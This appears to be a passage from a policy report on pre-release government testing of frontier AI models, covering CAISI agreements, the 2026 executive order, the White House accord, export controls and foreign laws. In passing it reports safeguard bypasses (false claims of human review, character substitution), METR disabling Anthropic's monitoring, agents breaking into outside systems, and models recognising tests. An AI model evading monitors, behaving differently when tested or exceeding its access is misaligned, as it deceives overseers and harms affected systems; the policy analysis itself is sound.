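In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI the following year. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that these agreements cover evaluations before release and related research.

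Developers sometimes give testers versions of their models with reduced safeguards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) also reports that testers working with Anthropic found that a user could get round a model's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

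By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That number doesn't measure coverage, because one model may account for several evaluations, some evaluations may have come after release, and there is no matching count of models released without testing.

Meta was not among the five labs taking part, so SecureWorld's conclusion that every major American frontier lab now takes part is true only if Meta isn't a major lab. Nvidia and Amazon, which also train large models, were not among the five either.

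The agreements also depend on the tester. SecureWorld notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. White House officials forced out its director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because of his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. A government can let a voluntary scheme lapse, and coverage would then fall even if every company were still willing to take part.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

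The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second voluntary route, with different testers and a narrower purpose. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so a model dangerous only in biology would fall outside the scheme. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency are to design the framework. The order does not mention CAISI, though the officials must consult the head of NIST.

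The order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it ahead of the public. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. Descriptions of the testing period are often slightly wrong on this point. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), for example, describes it as lasting up to 30 days before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered the government three days would still be within the order's terms. Some in the industry had wanted a maximum of 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

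Officials finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms that the tests are voluntary and deal only with cybersecurity. Goryachev reports that Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reviewed the framework with the White House on 3 and 4 August, but this does not show that any of them submitted a model for testing.

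The government has not published the framework. In a letter of 9 September (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), 28 organisations, from the left-wing Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to release it. They accept that parts may have to stay secret but argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. A company that hasn't seen the rules can hardly volunteer to follow them, so secrecy may keep coverage down.

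Five weeks later it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, adds that outsiders do not know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer that joined the American framework might have to withdraw from testing by Britain's AISI.

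### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page commitment with President Trump. It goes by two names. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Both describe the same signatories and the same four layers of oversight:

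- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems.
- A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

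The outside auditor examines a company's controls, which may or may not involve testing a model. Neither account of the accord mentions a deadline before release or a duty to share findings with other developers. A company could therefore comply fully with the accord without any shared testing in the sense used here. But the accord covers training as well as deployment, and an auditor who checked how a company contained its agents might have prevented the OpenAI intrusions of 2026.

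The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes this arrangement as a path towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

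Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed the accord and have agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five developers whose agreements CAISI has announced.

### Export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after the June order, the government showed that it could stop a release without a testing law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the publicly available version of the same model. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice it removed both models from public access until 1 July.

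The decision was not based on a safety test. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted it, and objects that the government had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. The decision's legal basis is also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export regulations a strained fit, partly because the Commerce Department has itself said that potential access to controlled information is not yet an export. The department could have tried to list the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

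OpenAI launched its next release, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked it to limit the launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved general release.

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing. He says the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that no developer can treat a request as optional after what happened to Anthropic. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the political right, calling the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The administration can point to the order's text, which expressly rules out reading it as authority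 for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The word "licensing" fits GPT-5.6 better than it fits Fable. OpenAI waited for approval before a general release, as a company would under a licensing system. Anthropic had already released Fable, so the government was recalling a product. A licensing system also needs a standard that applicants can try to meet, and if one exists, it is in a document the public can't read. Two cases in one month don't establish how officials have treated the models released since.

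In public health terms, the action against Anthropic was closer to quarantine than to compulsory vaccination, because the government isolated one suspected case and left everybody else alone. The threat of similar treatment may push other developers into testing, but it also gives them a reason to hide weaknesses from officials, because a reported jailbreak could get their product taken off the market. Conner worries more that, with secret rules, a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's for reasons unrelated to safety, or choose allies as the trusted partners who get early access. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model but require public disclosure and court review.

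### What the laws require

The European Union has gone furthest in making developers test for severe dangers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it is based and even if it makes the weights public. From August 2026 the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order its withdrawal.

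The Act lets developers do their own testing before release. A code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply, comes closer to requiring an outside test. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. They must also send the Commission a report on the model's risks. Signing is optional, because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

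The American state laws mainly require disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. The report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require developers to use any. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

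Disclosure can still increase testing indirectly, since a customer or journalist can ask why a report lists no outside evaluator. The size of this effect will depend on how the states apply their laws. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

Since 2023, China has required any company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, notes that this system is closely tied to censorship and state supervision. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were themselves testing models from companies including Alibaba and Moonshot, often with politically sensitive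 questions. China has the clearest example of compulsory outside testing before launch, but a model could pass by avoiding forbidden topics and still help with a cyberattack. The rules also cover services offered to the public in China, so they do little to control how people abroad use downloaded weights.

Attempts to require testing in the United States and Britain have not succeeded. A bill by Senator Mark Warner, now blocked, would have required developers to provide access to their models 45 days before release. The maximum in the June order is 30 days. In December 2026 the British business secretary rejected mandatory testing, so AISI still needs a developer's consent.

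| Arrangement | Binding? | Outside testing before release? | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No | Yes | None in law |
| June order and August framework | No, on paper | Yes, for hacking ability only | None in law, but export controls are an implicit threat |
| White House accord | No | Not specifically; an outside auditor checks company controls | None |
| AISI testing in Britain | No | Yes | None |
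| US export controls, as used in June | Yes | No | Loss of access to the model |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No; the developer must test | Fine, restriction or withdrawal |
| EU code of practice | Optional way to comply with the Act | Yes, with exceptions | The developer must show compliance another way |
| California | Yes | No; disclosure | Fine |
| New York | From January 2027 | No; disclosure | Fine |
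| Illinois | Yes, enacted | No; disclosure | Set by state law |
| China | Yes, for public services | Yes, mainly for content | The service may not launch |

### Coverage depends on the denominator

A developer counts as covered here if it is one of the five with an announced CAISI agreement. This is generous, because CAISI may not have tested every model from a developer that has agreed to testing. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, and names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot as other developers of frontier models. The table adds xAI, Amazon and Z.ai, the Chinese maker of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, to these eight to give a rough list of developers within about six months of the frontier.

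| What is counted | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The three leading American developers | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Eight American developers (adding xAI, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon) | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Eleven developers worldwide (adding Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai) | 5 of 11 | 45% |
| Three strong open-weight models (Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Ergo) | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI in 2025 | 1.45 of 2.45 billion | 59% |

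The list of eleven developers is debatable. Some may be more than six months behind in some abilities, and adding Alibaba would lower coverage to 42 per cent. But no reasonable list of developers worldwide would bring coverage close to the 100 per cent in the first row.

OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, Google reported 650 million monthly users in the same month, and Meta reported a billion monthly users in May 2025. These figures are over a year old, they mix weekly with monthly counts, and many people use more than one chatbot. The share of these users covered depends heavily on Meta. It would be 100 per cent if Meta were left out of the count or reached an agreement with CAISI. Adding the users of Chinese chatbots would lower the percentage.

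Open-weight models have the lowest coverage. It is not zero, since Google and OpenAI have published open-weight models too, but the three in the table matter more because they are among the most capable. Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can test it without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Such a test can warn defenders, but it comes too late to change the copies that people have already downloaded.

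The relevant row depends on the kind of harm. For accidents and casual misuse, the number of users is a reasonable guide to how much of the risk is covered by testing, and by that measure current coverage is substantial. For a determined attacker, the open-weight row becomes the relevant one within months, once open-weight models have the ability the attacker needs.

For behaviour that spreads between agents, coverage should be measured as a share of all running agents, but nobody appears to publish a count of them by developer. Even if the three leading developers ran 90% of all agents, their agreements with CAISI would not establish that the population had passed a threshold like those projected from Zhang and colleagues' work. The June framework tests only whether a model can hack, not whether it copies other agents.

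A mandate would also raise coverage more in some rows than in others. An American law that reached only American developers could bring in Meta, Nvidia and Amazon, raising worldwide coverage from 5 to 8 of 11 developers, or 73 per cent. Of the three open-weight models, it would add Ergo and leave out the two Chinese ones. If China's reviews counted as safety tests, worldwide coverage would already be 73 per cent, but those reviews mostly test for something else.

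The EU Act has the widest reach on paper. All eleven developers would have to evaluate any model above the compute threshold that they put on the European market. The share of developers legally required to run some kind of test could therefore approach 100 per cent, but almost none would be legally required to let an outsider test for catastrophic risks before release.

### Whether developers keep their promises

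Voluntary coverage depends on developers keeping their promises. Five of the six companies that signed the September accord, all except xAI, had already promised outside testing in clearer terms than the accord uses. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, told the Biden White House that they would have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. Nvidia joined them in September 2023.

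In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against the 2023 promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 53 per cent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, where eleven companies got zero. A company may do more than it discloses, particularly about security, so a low score isn't proof of a broken promise. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promises, its rivals can't either, and they have less reason to keep their own promises.

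Developers were slow at first to give government testers access to their models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers backed a plan for governments to test models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that, of four leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. The institute has since tested many models before release.

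Companies have also been late with safety documents elsewhere. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft in time and promised to finish it within three months, but took six. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Both companies eventually published the documents. Such delays matter less for a safety framework than for a test, because a test result that arrives after release can't prevent the release.

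It is too early to judge the September accord. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is the kind of outside check the accord calls for, but METR had done similar work before the accord. A developer that has cooperated in the past may also not submit its next model. Anthropic bypassed AISI with Mythos 5.1 and broke no law by doing so. If all eleven developers released the same number of models, and the five with CAISI agreements submitted four out of every five of theirs, 36 per cent of models worldwide would be covered, compared with 45 per cent if those five submitted every model.

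## Whom a mandate should cover and what it should require

Five of the eight leading American developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models. A law could require the other three to allow testing too, but this would reduce some dangers far more than others. What a law must achieve depends on how one model's risk is connected to the risk from other models, or how one developer's choice is connected to the choices of other developers.

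| Connection | What the rule must do | Whom it must bind | What incomplete coverage achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive harm, such as accidents and casual misuse | Cover the riskiest models first | Developers whose models cause most of the expected harm | Part of the benefit, in proportion to the risk covered |
| Weakest-link harm, such as an attack by someone who can pick any model | Cover every substitute | Everyone who offers a capable enough model, including foreign and open-weight developers | A delay, until an uncovered model catches up |
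| Contagious harm, such as unsafe behaviour that agents copy | Make running agents resistant and speed up their clean-up | Developers, and the companies that operate agents | Slower spread below the threshold and no sustained spread above it |
| Tipping, where developers test if enough others do | Bind a critical coalition | The developers whose refusal most discourages the others | Little if the coalition is too small, and nearly full participation if it is large enough |

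A legislature worried about additive harm can start with three or four companies and add others later. It can reasonably choose the first companies by size, using a measure such as revenue or training compute, because a model with more users has more chances to cause an accident.

A developer's size is a poor guide to whom a mandate should cover against weakest-link harm. Anthropic's proposed definition leaves out any developer that neither earns $500 million a year from AI nor spends $1 billion on research, however capable its model. Such a model could serve an attacker as well as a famous one. To cover every substitute, the law would have to define frontier models by their capabilities and apply to anyone who offers one in the country. Even then, it couldn't recall weights that a foreign developer had already published, so a national mandate would mainly delay this kind of harm.

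Defenders have to use that time. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes one way to do so under existing American law. If CAISI found that an unreleased model could attack critical systems, it would tell the government's cybersecurity agency. If the agency's director then judged that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could draw on an existing fund to help local governments and companies find and repair weak points.

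A law that only requires testing before release does not bind everyone it should when harm is contagious. It should also set a deadline for cleaning up affected agents, and that deadline should apply to every company that runs them, whether or not the company trained the model.

### Five ways to apply pressure

A requirement to be tested ensures that a test takes place but lets the developer decide how to respond. A gate would force the developer to act on every finding, which would raise effectiveness from 0.39 to 0.56 in the earlier illustration.

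A gate also delays safe models that the test wrongly flags. Suppose that 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and that the test catches 70 per cent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it will flag 13 on average, of which 3.5 are dangerous and 9.5 are safe. Since developers would have acted on 70 per cent of the true findings without a gate, the gate stops about one more dangerous release and delays nine or ten safe ones. That is worthwhile if the danger is a pandemic, but not if it is petty fraud.

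*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which examines whether the approval system for new drugs would suit frontier AI, argues that gates also improve the tests themselves. A drug company follows the regulator's testing rules closely because it can't sell the drug otherwise. It also wants a good reputation with the regulator because it will need approval for future products. A tester without a veto has less of this influence.

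A duty to publish is the easiest requirement to introduce. Khan calls transparency the most ready-to-build part of OpenAI's blueprint because companies' existing reports and California's law already provide templates. But the developer would write the report and decide what to redact, so she suggests that it also file an unredacted copy with a regulator. Publication helps most where customers or rivals respond to what they read. It could backfire with weakest-link harm, since attackers could also use a public list of untested models to decide where to look.

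Liability makes the developer pay after the harm. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, prefers product liability to an approval regime. The EU's strict liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026, compensate only individuals, so a government agency in the position of Services Australia could not use them.

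The main weakness of liability is that a company can lose only what it has. The test in the earlier example lowers the expected number of $10 billion disasters by 0.01, so outsiders would gain $100 million from it. A fully liable developer that owned only $2 billion would value the test at about $20 million. It would pay $1 million for the test, but would refuse if testing also meant a delay that cost it $50 million.

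Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, and an insurer might require a test before offering cover. American nuclear operators have to buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than the plant's own policy covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute. The policy and these contributions together provide about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a stronger financial interest in whether its rivals test than a shared reputation does. But insurers know much less about how often AI disasters happen than about how often reactor accidents do, and even $16 billion would cover only a small part of the cost of a pandemic.

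Governments can also refuse to buy untested models, and OpenAI's blueprint includes such a condition. An administration can usually add it to its own contracts without a new law. The condition is well suited to getting the first developer to test so that others follow. In the example of five developers who would each test only if enough others did, a test cost 10 but was worth only 2.6 to the first developer to take one. A government contract worth 7.5 would make testing worthwhile for that developer. Once all five were testing, each test would be worth 20 and the government could drop the condition. But the condition would not affect a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing to the government.

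### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

Amodei's November essay lists five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the frontier. Under the details Lifland quotes, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or third parties they license would test the models. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as an employee and would check that its safety practices work as described.

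The speed limit is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successors, and an agency could make this wait much longer. The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

These proposals go beyond testing before release and would also cover internal agents like those that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Lifland supports the assessments, tests and evaluators. He expects officials and companies to argue over every decision to block a model, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle these disputes, but he still prefers this to leaving the decisions to companies. To slow development, he would rather cap the computing power used for AI research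 than require proof of safety before each step.

OpenAI's blueprint, published in June, would require a CAISI evaluation only after CAISI had the expertise and capacity to do it. The law it proposes would also define when an updated model needed a new evaluation. CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

A rough calculation shows how much the deadline could matter. Suppose developers release 44 covered models a year at random times, CAISI has four teams, and each evaluation occupies one team for the full 30 days allowed. Although four teams could handle 48 models a year, releases would sometimes bunch together, so about 27 per cent of models would arrive when every team was busy and be released untested. If developers had to wait for a free team instead, the average wait would be about a month. With seven teams, fewer than 5 per cent of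 models would go untested under OpenAI's rule, and the average wait under the stricter rule would be less than a day.

Khan, who reviewed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, recommends either funding CAISI to keep pace with releases or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The calculation supports funding CAISI, because with enough teams the choice of default hardly matters.

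The two companies also disagree about state law. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that this could remove rules already in force years before CAISI has methods to replace them, since there is no agreed way yet to measure loss of control or AI's contribution to its own development. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every regulation, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz’s *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

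### Testers, legal powers and the comparison with drugs

Qualified testers are scarce. Khan writes that the private auditors OpenAI's blueprint relies on barely exist, and that CAISI would have to certify them first. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but there are thousands of banks and only a handful of frontier developers. Khan therefore suggests that government staff do the testing, which could be faster to set up and would avoid having companies pay their own auditors.

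Hiring is a bigger obstacle than funding. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and the think tank IFP asks for at least $84 million. Khan expects salaries to be the hard part, because people who can test these models can earn much more at the companies that build them. Many testers will come from those companies and may go back, so CAISI would need rules on recusal and on how soon a tester may join a company whose model they tested.

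Another difficulty is that the president probably has no power to compel testing, according to Ball and Frazier's May 2026 review of the likely statutes. They thought courts would reject the use of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to require developers to report on tests, lets officials gather information from companies, for example by inspecting their books. Ball and Frazier doubt that this power extends to making companies hand over a model.

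This is an argument against a mandate by executive order. Congress could pass a statute, which would also be harder for the next president to drop. The Defense Production Act could still be useful in the meantime. Ball and Frazier mention that it allows companies to make voluntary arrangements that might otherwise break antitrust law, and rivals may need that protection to test jointly.

Carpenter and Ezell themselves object that a system like drug approval assumes conditions that frontier AI mostly doesn't meet. A drug is a fixed molecule with a known sponsor. Regulators know most of the things that can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they will. They can see that a trial is happening, and a company can't easily sell a drug in secret. With frontier AI, anyone who has the weights can alter a model after approval, the company that deploys it may not be the one that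 trained it, and a model may behave better in a test than in use. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Bank stress tests before the 2008 crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

These problems count most against an approval gate, because an approving authority has to decide which model it has approved and what level of risk is acceptable. A tester can report a dangerous ability without settling either question. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval of AI models. They suggest that other kinds of AI regulation could produce the experience an approval system would need, and that large-scale training is hard to hide from the companies that supply the computing power.

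Drug regulation is also less orderly than the comparison implies. One study of drugs approved in 2008 found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

### Foreign rivals, small companies and outdated tests

If testing is a burden, developers might move to countries that don't require it. A law can prevent much of this by applying to every model offered in the country, as the EU's does, because a developer would then have to give up American customers to escape an American test. A foreign developer could still overtake those who stay, and that risk depends on whether the law delays research or only release. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier in December, so a month's halt to research would use up about a third of that lead. A month's test before release would cost the developer sales,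 but it could continue its research in the meantime.

Amodei's waiting period would slow research. On China, Mowshowitz summarises Amodei as saying that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can also slow China down, for example with tighter controls on chips. Lifland is less confident. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

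Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. He means that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Fixed costs support part of this charge, because they take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.05 per cent for one that earns $10 billion. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier. Whether the requirements protect incumbents depends on which companies the law covers and who pays for compliance.

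The government could pay for the tests or charge developers in proportion to revenue. Exempting small companies would be simpler, and would do little damage if harm is additive, with each developer contributing its own share. But if harm depends on the least safe developer (weakest-link harm), the exemption would undermine the mandate, because that developer could be an exempt company.

The other part of the charge is about who writes the rules, a worry shared by people who want regulation. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), a supporter of regulation warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's concern has not led him to delay Anthropic's public offering. Khan accepts that CAISI will need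 the companies' expertise to develop its tests, but she would have it publish the methods, get independent experts to validate them, and keep the final wording in public hands.

A rule can be good even if the company proposing it stands to benefit. As the racing example showed, a company may refuse to test alone and sincerely want a law that binds its rivals too. But the company's interest is a reason to examine the parts of its proposal that benefit it, such as OpenAI's automatic permission or the revenue threshold in Anthropic's definition.

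A law that specifies tests can also go out of date quickly. One that named the benchmarks of 2024 would already be useless, because current models have largely solved them. A testing law could instead name the dangers and leave the tests to CAISI, just as a hospital that requires its staff to have a flu vaccine doesn't specify the strains, which experts revise every year.

But Khan points out that an American agency can't rewrite binding requirements at will. It normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, which is slow but makes regulatory capture harder. Definitions can take even longer. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but four years later officials had not settled which incidents count. So a testing mandate should rely as little as possible on terms that officials must define, and should let testers change individual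 tasks without a new rule each time.

### Checking that developers comply

The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, published in November 2026, offers a middle course between trusting companies and dictating to them. It describes California's law as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then check their claims. The report favors starting this way because acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. Disclosure produces evidence that can inform stricter rules later.

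The report acknowledges that the verification half is unfinished. California still needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. It also has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports.

Under a testing mandate, inspectors would have to confirm that the model on sale is the one the testers saw, with the same safeguards, and that the developer made the changes it promised. In the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, diesel cars had passed official tests because their software recognised the laboratory test and reduced emissions only then. Researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to compare a model's behaviour under test with records of what it does for customers. This is especially necessary because a model can learn to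 recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it.

Penalties have to be larger when violations are less likely to be detected. If skipping a test saves a company $20 million and inspectors detect one violation in ten, the fine must exceed $200 million to deter the company. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be enough for a company with a turnover above about $7 billion.

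Karpf makes a similar point about outside evaluators. In September Amodei compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November proposals partly address this, since they would let the government block a model. Employees can also help with detection. Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest provisions to enact because it can be modeled on corporate fraud laws, as long as the law clearly defines which concerns it protects.

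### Is it fair to compel a company?

Most moral objections to compulsory vaccination come from the idea that people have authority over their own bodies. Even a safe injection is an intrusion, and the person who refuses it has usually done nothing wrong. Testing a company's model doesn't intrude on anyone's body. The developer also builds and profits from the model that puts others at risk, whereas an unvaccinated person didn't create the virus. Drivers already have to submit their cars to inspection, although most cars are safe, and few people think this violates anyone's rights.

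The arguments for compulsion carry over to AI better than the arguments against it. Jessica Flanigan (2014), in *A Defense of Compulsory Vaccination*, compares refusing a vaccine to celebrating a holiday by firing a gun into the air. Most bullets land harmlessly, but nobody has a right to impose that risk on bystanders, and the state may forbid it. Jason Brennan (2018), in *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination*, addresses the problem that one more unvaccinated person adds almost nothing to the danger. Under what he calls the clean hands principle, people have a duty not to take part in collectively imposing an unjust risk, even if their own share is negligible, and the state may enforce this duty.

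There are so few frontier developers that each one's contribution to the risk can be large, so Flanigan's simpler argument is enough and an AI mandate hardly needs Brennan's principle. Both arguments require the risk to be high enough to justify interference, since driving and cooking also endanger other people, and both would justify a test only if it reduces the risk. Compelling a company to take a worthless test would be less wrong than compelling someone to have a vaccine that doesn't work, but wrong for the same reason.

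Testers with access to a company's model weights could leak them, so a compulsory test should come with strict security and compensation for any loss. The United States already compensates people injured by vaccines from a fund paid for by a tax on each dose. Bystanders whom a badly contained test might harm have an even stronger claim to such protection than companies do, because they have no say in the testing.

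Requiring approval before release is harder to defend as fair when the developer wants to publish a model's weights and sell nothing. American courts are very suspicious of laws that require official permission before publication. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech, though it later withdrew the opinion. Weights are less obviously speech than source code that people can read. Still, requiring an academic group to wait for approval before publishing them would raise a free-speech question that a rule for a commercial service mostly avoids.

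### The case for keeping testing voluntary

Compulsion could make the tests worse. METR got its deepest look inside AI companies, and succeeded in disabling Anthropic's monitoring, because the companies agreed to the tests. A company that could lose its licence or pay a huge fine over such a finding would have its lawyers decide what METR saw. It would supply only what the statute required, and its engineers would stop volunteering results they didn't understand, which may be the most useful information a tester can get.

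Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for unintentional violations they report. The system has collected more than two million reports, many about errors that no inspector would have discovered.

Voluntary testers can also start testing for a new kind of misbehaviour almost as soon as it appears, without publishing an official notice or disputing whether the law covers it. And a voluntary scheme that doesn't work is easier for officials to end, because a compulsory one acquires staff, contractors and compliance departments with a reason to keep it.

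Ball and Frazier propose that CAISI test new models two or three weeks before general release, and they think self-interest would lead the companies to take part. They argue that no developer wants to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after bypassing a federal test, and that all would prefer a short, predictable test to the alternatives. They add that the government would have to guard what it learned as carefully as it guards reports of software flaws, or companies would stop cooperating.

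But one of the alternatives they have in mind is a mandate. They tell companies that a voluntary system is the most likely way to avoid a compulsory one, so their argument depends partly on the possibility of a law. Companies would lose that reason to accept a voluntary system if they became sure that Congress would never act. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* might encourage them to think so, because it reports that Sacks considers the fears about AI overblown.

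A voluntary scheme also gets candid reports only from the developers that join, and those that stay out may have the most to hide. Aviation combines compulsory inspections of airlines with confidential reporting. An AI law could do the same by requiring a basic set of tests and ruling out fines for problems that developers voluntarily report and fix. Extending that protection to lawsuits would be harder. Companies will still hesitate to write reports that victims can use in court, but barring that use may deprive victims of the best evidence of what the developer knew.
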